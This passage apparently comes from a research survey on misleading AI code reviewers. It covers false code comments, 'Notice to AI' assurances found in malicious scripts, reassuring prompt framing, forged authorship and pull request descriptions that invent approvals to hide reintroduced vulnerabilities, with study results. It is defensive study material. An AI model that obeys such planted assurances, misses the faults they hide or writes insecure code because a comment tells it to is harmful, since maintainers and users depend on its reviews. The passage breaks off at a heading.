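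Explanations are also hard to separate from code. A reviewer can easily delete comments and descriptions, but a function name such as `check_permission` still implies a check that the function may not perform. The reviewer could replace every name with a meaningless label, but the code would then be much harder to read.

The other defense is to check every explanation before relying on it, which is the right approach for many claims. In the customer lookup, for example, the line below the comment shows that the comment is false. An agent that can open files and run tests can also check claims about distant parts of a project. Better models should be able to catch more planted evidence of this kind.

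But reading code, however skillfully, won't reveal the settings of a gateway that the reviewer can't reach. Nor will it confirm that someone reviewed the change in a private meeting, or that a customer's system sends only numbers. Checking can also lead to more untrusted text. If the description cites a bug report as proof that the gateway works, the attacker may have written the bug report too. The reviewer eventually needs a source that the attacker could not have written, such as a reply from the person who runs the gateway.

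A reviewer that can't reach such a source can say that the deletion is safe only if the gateway checks permissions, and ask the maintainer to confirm, instead of giving a verdict. That conditional statement is true in both projects. But the maintainer then has to do the checking, and may soon start approving pull requests without looking if every other one comes with a question like this.

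## False comments inside the code

Attackers can easily put false claims in code comments. Researchers can also test the effect of comments easily, by changing only the comments and comparing a model's answers. The results depend heavily on the task. False comments with fixed wording have had little overall effect on models that look for vulnerabilities, but they have often misled models that predict a program's output. Comments also strongly influence the code that models write.

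### Vulnerable samples with different comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether false comments stop models from finding vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 vulnerable code samples: 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Most were 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained one known vulnerability that a static analyser could also find.

The samples came in several versions with identical code. One version had no comments, and others had accurate comments that pointed out the vulnerability, neutral comments that didn't mention security, or misleading comments, such as a claim that a query built by joining strings is parameterised. In a fifth version, which Thornton calls adversarial, the comments cited invented security reviews and claimed that some outside system made the code safe. In Thornton's published example, the comments also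 order the reviewer not to report the vulnerability, so this version combines planted evidence with a planted instruction. The first 30 samples had three more versions, with forged sign-offs, distracting detail or false technical arguments that cited real standards.

Five commercial models reviewed every version under three different system prompts. Three open models reviewed only the bare code and the adversarial version, under the plainest prompt, which asked for a list of vulnerabilities. Of the 9,366 evaluations, 417 failed with errors. Thornton counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's reply contained at least one keyword from a list written for that sample.

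The table gives the results under the plain prompt. A sample is "newly missed" if the model detected the fault in the bare code but not in the version with adversarial comments, and "newly detected" if the reverse happened.

| Model | Detection rate, no comments | Detection rate, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly detected | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
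| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

No model's detection rate moved by more than five percentage points, and three of the eight models did slightly better with the adversarial comments than without them. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which looks only at the samples where the two answers differ. If comments made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. DeepSeek Chat's answer changed on six samples, and five of the changes were towards detection. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction,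 is

p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14 / 64 ≈ 0.219.

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant, and this was the lowest of the eight.

The simpler misleading comments, which most resemble the one in the customer lookup, lowered detection in all five commercial models, but only by about one to four points. Accurate comments that pointed out the vulnerability raised detection by at most three points, and DeepSeek Chat still missed 8% of the faults. A model that relied heavily on comments should have improved much more when the comments identified the vulnerability.

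The more elaborate comments made almost no difference to detection when compared with bare code on the same samples. Thornton tried them only on the first 30 samples, which included no Java and were easier. Models detected 98.0% of the faults in the bare versions of those samples, against 90.5% for the other 70. This is why detection appeared 2 to 11 points higher with the elaborate comments than on the bare code for all 100 samples.

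### Misses behind a small average

Adversarial comments could still have caused individual misses. Under the plain prompt, the five commercial models newly missed 14 vulnerabilities in 473 comparisons, or about 3%, and newly detected 13. When the prompt warned that comments were untrusted, the new misses fell to four. The open models newly missed 34 vulnerabilities in 300 comparisons and newly detected 40.

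Some of these changes were probably chance. Thornton ran each combination once, reasoning that leading models give nearly the same verdict every time at the low randomness setting used. This reasoning is less convincing for the open models, whose answers changed on 22 to 29 of the 100 samples. Those models may have been inconsistent, or the comments may have hidden some faults and drawn attention to others. Repeated runs could show which explanation is right. An average near zero fits both, but the second would be worse for a project under attack, because an attacker can choose which fault to submit.

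Three commercial models missed the fault in one Java sample when the code included the adversarial comment. The fault is in a multi-step authorisation process that depends on state the code leaves implicit. Three failures on the same sample are harder to attribute to chance, though a sample that is difficult for every model will also produce more random misses.

The keyword scoring may have counted other misses as detections. For example, a reply saying the code is safe because a review had ruled out SQL injection makes an induced false claim, but it could count as a detection because it contains the words "SQL injection". Such errors would raise the detection count for the commented version, since only that version contains a false assurance for the model to repeat. Thornton argues instead that they cancel out because the same keywords apply to both versions. In an audit of 74 replies, Thornton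 found that one of the 14 replies to elaborate comments repeated the false assurance in this way. Such repetition was therefore probably uncommon, although with so few replies the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

Thornton also gave the models no safe code. A model that flags nearly everything, as GPT-4o-mini did in the neutral tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, would therefore score well whatever the comments claimed, even if it was bad at telling true reassuring comments from false ones.

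### False notices in malicious scripts

Attackers have already used comments against automated reviewers. In March 2026, threat researchers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found them in scripts that customers were running on its network to tunnel traffic (Cloudflare, 2026). The scripts contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, headed "Notice to AI", that described the code as legitimate and harmless.

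Cloudflare first tested such notices on short extracts of about 1,500 words. The notices made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code, which Cloudflare attributes to the models treating the excessive assurances as a warning sign. That would be sound reasoning, because such a notice is evidence of an attack. Honest programmers often describe a query as parameterised, but they rarely write to AI reviewers to insist that a script is harmless.

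The second experiment used 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. The researchers scattered between 1 and 1,000 false notices through each script and made 18,400 calls to seven models, which they do not name. Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The other six models' rates changed by anything from a 5-point fall to a 10-point rise. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without any.

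Cloudflare treats the ratio of comments to code as the most important factor. The models detected 67.3% of the scripts when no comments were added, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 98% to 99% when they made up more than a quarter of it. Cloudflare thinks a few comments can sway a model without arousing suspicion, but a large number make the attack easier to detect.

Much of this difference probably comes from file size. The same number of notices takes up a larger share of a small script than of a big one, and the models were far better at judging small scripts to begin with.

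| Script size | Number of scripts | Detected, no added notices | Detected, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Among scripts of similar size, 20 notices changed detection by about seven points at most. The results for each model, which cover the same scripts at every level, show a similar pattern. Averaged over the seven models, detection was 68.0% with no notices, 67.4% with 20 and 74.6% with 1,000. Adding 1,000 false notices therefore raised detection by about 7 points, not 30. These averages leave out malformed replies. With very many comments, two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, which could cause problems for a system that needs a clear answer before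 it blocks a script.

The language of the comments mattered too. One model flagged 68% of the scripts when they had 1,000 notices in English and 82% when the notices were in Russian, although the code was the same. The comments therefore affected the model's verdicts, but the switch to Russian made it flag more scripts, which an attacker would not want.

Cloudflare's task differs from Thornton's because the reviewer has to judge what a script is for, and a phishing page may contain no vulnerability. Every script in Cloudflare's test was malicious, so the results don't show how often a model would flag a harmless script with the same notices.

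### Predicting what a program will output

Models have been easier to mislead about what a program does. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models short Python programs and asked what each program would output for a given input. The 1,279 questions came from two existing test sets, one of synthetic functions and one of human-written solutions to coding problems. Each question had one right answer, which the researchers could confirm by running the program.

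They then altered the programs without changing the right answers, and the models gave 23.2% fewer correct answers on average. Thornton cites this figure as the effect of misleading natural language, but half the weight in the average goes to changes to the code itself, such as renaming variables and adding sections that never run. The comparison still holds, because comments that misdescribed the code reduced correct answers by 24.1% on their own, a relative fall equal to about 13 percentage points.

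The fall shrank to 14.9% when the models reasoned through the program step by step before answering. Lam and colleagues also tried comments with a plausible but wrong hint about the result. These cut correct answers by 19.7% when models answered at once and by 6.2% when they reasoned step by step. Telling models to ignore comments barely helped unless the models also reasoned step by step.

OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high-effort setting, answered every question from the human-written set correctly when the programs had no comments. With false hints, its score fell to about 72%, even though it wrote more than three times as much reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point on the same questions. The gap between these two reasoning models of the same period suggests that long reasoning alone doesn't make a model resistant. All these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

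Lam and colleagues also reversed the task, giving the output and asking for an input that would produce it. Accuracy rose slightly with the misleading descriptions. The researchers found that these comments had accidentally encouraged shortcuts, which reached a valid answer because many inputs can lead to the same output. Wrong hints about the result still cut accuracy by 20%.

### Steering the code that models write

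Comments have their strongest measured effect when a model writes code. Thornton contrasts the small changes in detection with success rates of 75% to 100% for attacks on code generation, but neither end of that range is a good comparison. The 75% figure comes from *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025), where the attack comes through external information the assistant uses. The 100% figure comes from a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, which involved no code generation.

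*MaPPing Your Model* (Heibel and Lowd, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison, though it used short instructions in the prompt instead of code comments. It tested seven models on 16 programming tasks, with and without an added instruction that would introduce a particular weakness. Without the instruction, the models wrote only a few vulnerable programs. With it, every model introduced that weakness in at least 75% of the tasks, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. In a separate test with simpler flaws, the models that were best at programming were also the best at following the malicious instructions.

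In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten open models 700 unfinished Python web functions, each with a comment describing an insecure way to finish it. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completed functions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary coding tasks.

The comments account for only part of this gap. All the attack tasks were web functions that passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for a vulnerability. The prompt also told the model to complete whatever the marked comments described, so a model that followed them was doing what the user had asked. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would change only the comment. The models they tested were also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the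 larger models behind commercial assistants.

Models trained only to predict text produced vulnerable code about as often (86.5% on average) as models further trained to follow instructions (84.5%), so the tendency seems to start early in training. In published code, a comment usually comes just before code that does what it describes, so a model that has learned to predict code tends to write code that fits the comment.

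Training a model to write secure code may not remove this habit. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods meant to make generated code more secure. The attacks mostly changed comments and descriptions in the prompt, for instance by turning advice to validate input into advice not to. Under these attacks, only 3% to 17% of the outputs were both secure and working. Some of the rest were broken rather than insecure, so the attacks introduced vulnerabilities less often than these figures suggest.

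### Whether checking explains the difference

One explanation is that a reviewer can check a comment against the code, while a model writing code has nothing to check it against yet. In the finished customer lookup, the line below the comment shows that the query is not parameterised. If the function were still empty and a comment described a query built by joining strings, no code would contradict it, and the model would probably treat the comment as a specification.

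Thornton offers a similar explanation and two others. Models may have learned to distrust comments because they trained on many projects where comments and code disagree, or they may recognise familiar patterns of vulnerable code regardless of the surrounding text. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

In the output-prediction tests in *CodeCrash*, false comments misled models even though they had the full code and could have exposed each comment by tracing the program. Tracing a loop takes many steps, whereas a query built by joining strings is visible in a single line. This suggests that a false comment works better when it is harder to check. The smaller losses with step-by-step reasoning fit that explanation, as does the Java sample with the complicated authorisation process.

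Thornton's adversarial comments fit less well with the idea that models resist only the claims they can check. Some of the comments relied on outside systems that the model could not see, so checking the code could not have disproved them. These comments had effects similar to those of the false claim that a query is parameterised, but they would have been much more effective if models resisted only checkable claims. The models seem to have reported suspicious code whether or not the comment excusing it could be true. That policy resists planted evidence but causes more false alarms on honest work, which Thornton could not measure without safe samples.

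The detection and generation experiments differ not only in whether the code exists, but also in whether the planted text conflicts with the user's request. In the generation experiments, the planted text described what to write, and a model could follow it while still doing what the user asked. In the detection experiment, the user asked for faults, and the comments gave reasons not to report them. The models may have been following the user in both cases. A fairer test, which none of these experiments ran, would use the same false claim for both tasks, for example that another part of the program has already checked the customer's name. One copy of a model would review a finished function with that claim in a comment, and another copy would be given the claim and write the function from scratch. If the claim rarely changed the review but often led the second copy to leave out a safeguard,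 the checking explanation would have much better support.

Thornton also tested only short samples that each fitted in one file and contained one fault. In a real project, the evidence against a comment may be in other files that the reviewer never opens. Thornton also fixed the comments in advance. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, report that comments revised against a detector succeeded in over 90% of cases, far more than a fixed baseline. Their detectors ran on older or smaller models than the commercial ones Thornton tested, so current reviewers may be harder to fool. Even so, a reviewer's resistance to fixed comments is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapts them.

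Finally, the prompt asked for vulnerabilities, which primed the models to look for them. Developers often ask an assistant to explain a function or summarise a file instead. An assistant asked to explain the customer lookup might falsely say that the function uses a parameterised query. An experiment that counts detected vulnerabilities would not record this induced false claim about security.

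## How framing, authorship and earlier verdicts shift a judgement

Thornton asked the models to report vulnerabilities, and false comments rarely stopped them. Other researchers have kept the code the same but changed the request, or added a line about who wrote the code or what an earlier scan found. These changes in framing have often shifted verdicts much further than false comments did.

### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

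*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on the same files under five prompts. The neutral tests described earlier used one of these prompts. A later version, by Alexopoulos and colleagues, added Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 497 files came from real CVEs involving SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser), and reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The median file had 707 lines and the median repair changed five lines, so telling the vulnerable version from the repaired one often depended on a very small difference.

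Two of the other prompts suggested that the code was faulty and two suggested that it was safe, with a weak and a strong version of each. The strong versions named a type of vulnerability and asserted that it was present or absent. Every prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict, a line number, the relevant code and an explanation.

When the prompt asserted that the code was free of the vulnerability, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, or from 240 files to 9. Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. Prompts that suggested a fault made much less difference, mainly because most models already flagged at least 88% of the repaired files under the neutral prompt.

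These results show that the models were susceptible to framing, but they don't demonstrate an attack. The false assurance was in the reviewer's own prompt, which an outside contributor can't normally edit. A model may also have good reason to believe the person who gives it a task, since a maintainer who says that a file has no SQL injection may have checked. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested separately whether a contributor's text could mislead deployed reviewers.

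### Author names, task wording and earlier results

Shahriar and colleagues tested milder cues on three commercial models (GPT 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and five open ones (Mistral Small 3, Qwen3 Coder Next, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of Llama). They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions, plus 1,242 vulnerable samples in Java and 970 in Python. They tried a reassuring and an alarming version of each cue, with two wordings of each.

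They measured susceptibility as the gap between the two versions, relative to the neutral detection rate:

susceptibility = |R₋ − R₊| / R₀

Here R₋, R₊ and R₀ are the detection rates with the alarming version, the reassuring version and a neutral prompt, respectively. For example, Llama 3.3 detected 45.5% of the C and C++ faults after a warning about security breaches, 10.6% after a remark about the benefits of recognising safe code, and 52.2% with neither. The first two rates differ by about 35 points, which is 67% of the neutral rate.

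The table gives the first wording of each cue. The susceptibility figures are averages over all eight models, all three languages and both wordings. The last column compares the reassuring version with the neutral prompt, using only the C and C++ results for the first wording.

| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility | Change in detection when reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
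| Author | A principal security engineer who once worked at Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% | −3.9 points |
| Task framing | Recognising safe code keeps development moving | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach | 33.2% | −25.4 points |
| Earlier result | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% | −9.5 points |

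The last column is the relevant measure for an attacker who wants a model to say that faulty code is fine. Susceptibility ignores the direction of the change, so it also counts the extra faults that models find when the framing is alarming.

The remark about keeping development moving had the largest effect, although it contains no information about the code. It lowered detection in all eight models, by 12 to 42 points. Asking a model to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines lowered detection by 3.5 points on average, while asking it to identify violations raised detection by 16.1. The way a maintainer words a review prompt can therefore change the results considerably, even if the maintainer doesn't intend it.

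Author reputation had a less reliable effect. Crediting the code to the security engineer lowered detection by 7 to 18 points in both Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral, but raised it in the other four. Claude's detection rate rose by about ten points whether the prompt named the security engineer or the junior developer. An attacker who forged a famous name without knowing which model would review the code might make the review stricter.

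Claude called 12 vulnerable functions safe only when they were attributed to the expert, and 15 only when they were attributed to the junior developer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing biases that cancel out. The differences could also be random, since the split is close to even and Claude's gap was not statistically significant. Repeating the runs with the same author would show how many verdicts change by chance.

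Earlier results had a larger effect when they were explicit. Among five models that responded in the expected direction, a statement that an analysis had marked the code safe changed detection by 11.1 points on average, while a statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks changed it by 4.1. When GPT 5.2 was told that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable, the share of vulnerable functions it flagged fell by nine points, the opposite of the expected effect.

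Authorship also influences human reviewers. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and use of AI. The engineers rated code as lower in quality and less secure when the label named a junior author, though the gap in overall rating was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. The AI label had no detectable effect, and 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code themselves. The junior label did not change how many comments the engineers left. Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, so the experiment does not show whether engineers miss more bugs in a senior colleague's work.

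In a simulated review pipeline, Shahriar and colleagues combined all three cues in text that a contributor could control. Each model then missed between 16% and 97% of what it had detected earlier.

The researchers had the models reply with a verdict and an explanation of at most ten words, with nothing before them. They acknowledge that the limit may have constrained the models' reasoning. In the output-prediction tests by Lam and colleagues, false comments misled models less when the models reasoned step by step, so a reviewer allowed to reason through the code before answering might resist these cues better.

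### Less willing to flag, or less able to tell

If a reviewer misses more vulnerabilities after a reassuring remark, the detection rate alone can't show why. The reviewer may have become worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or it may tell them apart as well as before but require stronger evidence before it flags anything.

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, and its detection rate falls from 80% to 50%.

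| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 80 | 40 | 0.40 |
| After, less willing to flag | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| After, less able to tell | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |

In the last row, a flag says nothing about whether the function is vulnerable, and the reviewer might as well toss a coin.

Decision theory shows why context would affect willingness. An ideal reviewer should flag a function when

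[P(vulnerable) / P(safe)] × [P(code | vulnerable) / P(code | safe)] > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The first ratio is the odds that the function is vulnerable before the reviewer reads it. A trustworthy author or a clean scan lowers these odds. The second ratio measures the evidence from the code. For a skilled reviewer, it is high for vulnerable functions and low for safe ones. The right-hand side depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so a remark about delays from false alarms raises it. All three cues therefore change how strong the evidence from the code must be, without changing the evidence itself.

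Shahriar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They plotted the change in the false positive rate against the change in the detection rate for 48 combinations of model, cue and wording. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.916 to 1.073. They compare the effect to a volume knob. When a cue lowered a model's detection rate by ten percentage points, it typically lowered the false positive rate by about ten points too.

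The next table shows what happened when the prompt mentioned the benefits of recognising safe code. Each cell gives the neutral result first.

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 91.3% → 54.0% | 90.8% → 56.6% | 0.5 → −2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% → 10.6% | 49.4% → 6.9% | 2.8 → 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% → 50.9% | 83.1% → 42.6% | −1.5 → 8.3 |
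| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% → 69.1% | 86.0% → 67.1% | 4.1 → 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 53.5% | 63.5% → 48.6% | 9.7 → 4.8 |

These models could barely tell the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones even under the neutral prompt. That weakens the volume-knob result, because if a model's verdict hardly depends on whether the fault is there, any cue must change both rates by about the same amount. The slope shows that the cues didn't make these models noticeably better at the task, but it can't show that a cue would leave a skilled reviewer's ability intact. Claude's difference halved in the table, but it stayed at about ten points when the cue was an earlier safe verdict.

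In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, the same subtraction gives GPT-4o-mini a difference of 0.972 − 0.968 = 0.004 under the neutral prompt and 0.036 − 0.020 = 0.016 when the prompt asserted that the code was safe. The model went from flagging almost every file to flagging almost none, and could hardly tell the two kinds of file apart under either prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's difference rose from 0.017 to 0.206, so the false assurance, surprisingly, had apparently made it better at telling the files apart.

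Two features of the experiment could explain this without any real improvement. If a reviewer flags nearly every file, both rates are near 100% and the difference between them is near zero, however well the reviewer can rank the files. Making it flag fewer files can reveal an ability it already had. The strong prompt also named the type of vulnerability, unlike the neutral prompt. This may have focused Sonnet on that type and stopped it from flagging other faults in the repaired files, some of which were real. A neutral prompt that named the same type of vulnerability would help separate these explanations.

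Greater reluctance to flag code is still dangerous when an attacker causes it. The experiments added the reassuring remark to both vulnerable and safe code, so models that missed more faults also raised fewer false alarms. An attacker would add it only to the vulnerable change. If GPT 5.2 reviewed honest changes under the neutral prompt and the attacker's changes with the reassuring remark, the rates in the table suggest it would flag 86% of the safe honest changes and 69% of the attacker's vulnerable ones. Flagged code would then be more likely to be safe than unflagged code.

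Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were not simply making sensible use of the context. They say closer inspection of a junior developer's code should find more real faults without producing more false alarms, yet false alarms rose almost as much as detections. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an ideal reviewer who can't settle the matter from the code should flag more of a less reliable author's work, and some of those extra flags will be wrong. The paper's evidence about the models' explanations is stronger.

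### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

When GPT 5.2 was told that a security expert had written the code, it correctly flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe both under the neutral prompt and when told the author was a junior developer. It identified the actual fault in only two of the nine, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five. In those five cases, attributing the code to an expert changed the verdict without helping the model find the vulnerability.

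Models often give wrong reasons even without such cues. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared each reason with the fix for the CVE and found that 46% to 71% of correct verdicts under the neutral prompt had wrong reasons. *Beyond True or False* (2026) counts an analysis as successful only if the verdict is correct and the reasoning matches an expert's account of the cause and the trigger.

By that stricter standard, false assurance had a very different effect on the strongest and weakest models. Opus 4.5 had the right reason for 54.0% of its detections under the neutral prompt and 61.5% when the prompt asserted that the code was safe. Multiplying by the detection rates gives the share of all vulnerable files for which both the verdict and the reason were right:

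- neutral prompt: 0.957 × 0.540 ≈ 52%
- prompt asserting safety: 0.888 × 0.615 ≈ 55%

Opus therefore made fewer detections overall, but the number it could justify did not fall. The name of the vulnerability in the strong prompt may have helped here too. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer justified detections under the false assurance. If 71% of its 240 detections under the neutral framing had the wrong reason, about 70 had the right one, but under the false assurance it made only nine detections in total.

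A wrong reason also makes a correct warning easier to dismiss, because the contributor can truthfully say that the reported fault does not exist.

Asking a second model to check the explanation may not solve this. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis that contradicted itself. A structured check caught the contradiction, but a language model that judged the analysis as a whole rated it free of errors. The paper attributes such mistakes to judges that assume an analysis is coherent because parts of it sound right, without checking whether those parts are consistent with each other.

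### Why some faults are easier to talk away

Some vulnerabilities, such as a copy into a fixed-size buffer with no length check, are visible in a line or two. Others require the reader to work out what the program will do. For example, a division looks harmless unless the reader realises that the divisor can be zero, which may depend on several earlier steps.

Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common types of weakness in their C and C++ data into these two groups. Cues about the author changed detection by 17.0 points on average for faults that need reasoning and 8.6 for faults with a visible pattern. An explicit earlier verdict changed it by 19.7 and 12.6 points. The two researchers who sorted the weaknesses disagreed about race conditions, which depend on the timing of events, and eventually counted them as visible patterns. Moving race conditions to the other group would change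 the author-cue averages to 15.8 and 9.0, so that choice doesn't explain the gap.

Their explanation is that a fault that needs reasoning leaves the model close to undecided. The code looks mostly correct, so a small influence from the context can change the verdict. An unchecked copy into a buffer is such strong evidence of a fault that the same influence makes no difference. In the inequality above, the evidence from the code would far exceed what the reviewer needs, even after an expert's name has raised that threshold. This explanation also fits the results on false comments, which misled models more often about a program's output than about faults visible in one line.

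Strong enough framing lowers detection of both subtle and obvious faults. The remark about keeping development moving lowered it by 30.4 points for faults that need reasoning and 27.3 points for visible patterns. Defenders therefore can't assume that an assistant will catch an obvious fault despite such reassurance, nor can attackers count on a subtle one being much easier to hide.

In the earlier version of the CVE study, Mitropoulos and colleagues found that it was easier to talk models out of reporting injection faults than memory faults. A query built by joining strings is easy to see, but deciding whether it is dangerous means knowing where the input came from and whether other code has already cleaned it. In a file of 700 lines, that can take a good deal of reasoning. The researchers also examined 34 vulnerable files that all four models missed when the prompt asserted safety. Most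 lacked a protection that a reader could plausibly regard as unnecessary overhead. No line in such a file looks wrong, so the reviewer has to notice that the protection is missing.

However, resistance to reassurance doesn't always reflect skill. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found that models flagged 75% of the functions that failed to release a resource, such as memory or an open file, but also 73% of the safe ones. The paper attributes this partly to incomplete extracts of code, which led models to invent evidence about when the program released the resource. Shahriar and colleagues class missing memory release as a visible pattern, and it was among the faults least affected by the author's name. A model that flags such code whether or not the fault is there will be equally hard to talk out of correct and false warnings.

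## Pull request descriptions that explain a vulnerability away

Most of the framing experiments put the reassuring remark in the reviewer's own prompt. The pull request description is an easier route for attackers, because contributors write it and projects expect it to explain the change. An attacker can use it to give a harmless-sounding reason for deleting a security check. In recent tests on whole pull requests, the strongest review agents usually rejected such changes anyway, but weaker agents often approved them, especially when they couldn't verify the reason.

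### Where a reviewer could check each claim

Suppose a pull request replaces the parameterised query in the customer lookup with the version that joins strings. The contributor could defend the change with any of these claims:

| Where a reviewer could check | Example of a claim | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| In the diff | "This only tidies the function and doesn't change what it does" | Comparing the removed lines with the added ones |
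| Elsewhere in the repository | "Every caller already restricts the name to a fixed list" | Finding and reading all the callers |
| Only outside the repository | "The security team approved this change last week" | Asking the security team |

The diff disproves the claim about tidying, because it shows that the placeholder was removed. To check the claim about callers, the reviewer has to find every call to the function and trace the name back to where it enters the program. Reading the code won't show whether a security team approved anything.

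A reviewer's tools also affect what it can check. If a description says the current version crashes on a certain input, an agent that can run code can try that input, while an agent that can only read code has to work out what would happen. An agent with web access can look up a CVE cited in the description. CodeRabbit, a company that sells a widely used review agent, says its product indexes linked tickets, earlier pull requests and team decisions. Such an agent might find a record of the claimed approval or notice that there isn't one, though on many public projects the attacker could have opened the ticket.

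A reviewer doesn't always need to check a claim, because the code may be unsafe even if the claim is true. The string-joining query would be open to SQL injection even if the security team had approved it, so the reviewer can reject the change from the code alone. The deleted permission check on the payments page is harder to judge, because only the gateway's settings show whether the deletion is safe.

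### The same code under fifteen descriptions

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested how much the description matters when the code stays the same. They took 150 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, and reintroduced each one in a pull request that undid its fix. Two language models then wrote a title and description for each change in 15 styles, such as a bug fix, a routine cleanup or an urgent repair during an outage, which produced 2,250 malicious pull requests. The main test used 1,062 of them, all of which had got past at least one of two cheap models, so the rejection rates are for relatively difficult cases.

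Eight review agents, each running on a different model, reviewed every pull request once. They could read the diff and the project's files, search the code, and look at other pull requests and reviews, but could not run anything. The researchers had removed the detailed commit history, which would have revealed the original fix. The review prompt did not mention security, and an approval merged the change.

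Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, followed by GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. These three rejected about 70% or more of the pull requests under every style of description. The table gives approximate results for the five weaker agents, which ran on GPT-5.4-nano, Grok Code Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

| What the description claims | Where a reviewer could check | Rejected by the weaker agents |
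|---|---|---|
| Someone already approved the change | Outside the repository | Under 35% |
| Another package's new version requires the change | Mostly outside the repository | Under 35% |
| The change fixes a bug that users see | Elsewhere in the repository, or by running the code | Under 40% |
| The change only tidies the code | In the diff | About half |
| The change improves security | Often in the diff | About half |

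Melo and colleagues conclude that claims are most persuasive when the agent can't check them, and their comparison of two descriptions of the same code supports this. When one description mentioned tests that weren't in the diff, GPT-5.4-nano often rejected the change and pointed out that the tests were missing. The other description cited an invented earlier review, which nothing in the diff contradicted. However, a rejection for missing tests doesn't show that the agent noticed the vulnerability.

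Where a claim could be checked does not fully predict how often it misled the agents. The bug-fix description misled the weaker agents almost as often as the invented approval, even though the evidence needed to check it was largely in the repository. This may be partly because these agents couldn't run the code to see whether the bug existed. Claims of improved security were among the least effective, although the researchers class them with claims that depend on the rest of the repository. They note that such a claim is less convincing when the diff visibly removes a safeguard.

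An invented approval may also persuade the agent, whether or not it can be checked, because it implies that someone with authority has already made the decision, which makes questioning it seem unnecessary. A fairer test would compare two invented approvals attributed to the same authority, one with a record the agent could look up and one without. If the agent looked up the record and rejected the false claim, but approved the change when no record was available, checkability would be the better explanation.

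### Differences between the agents

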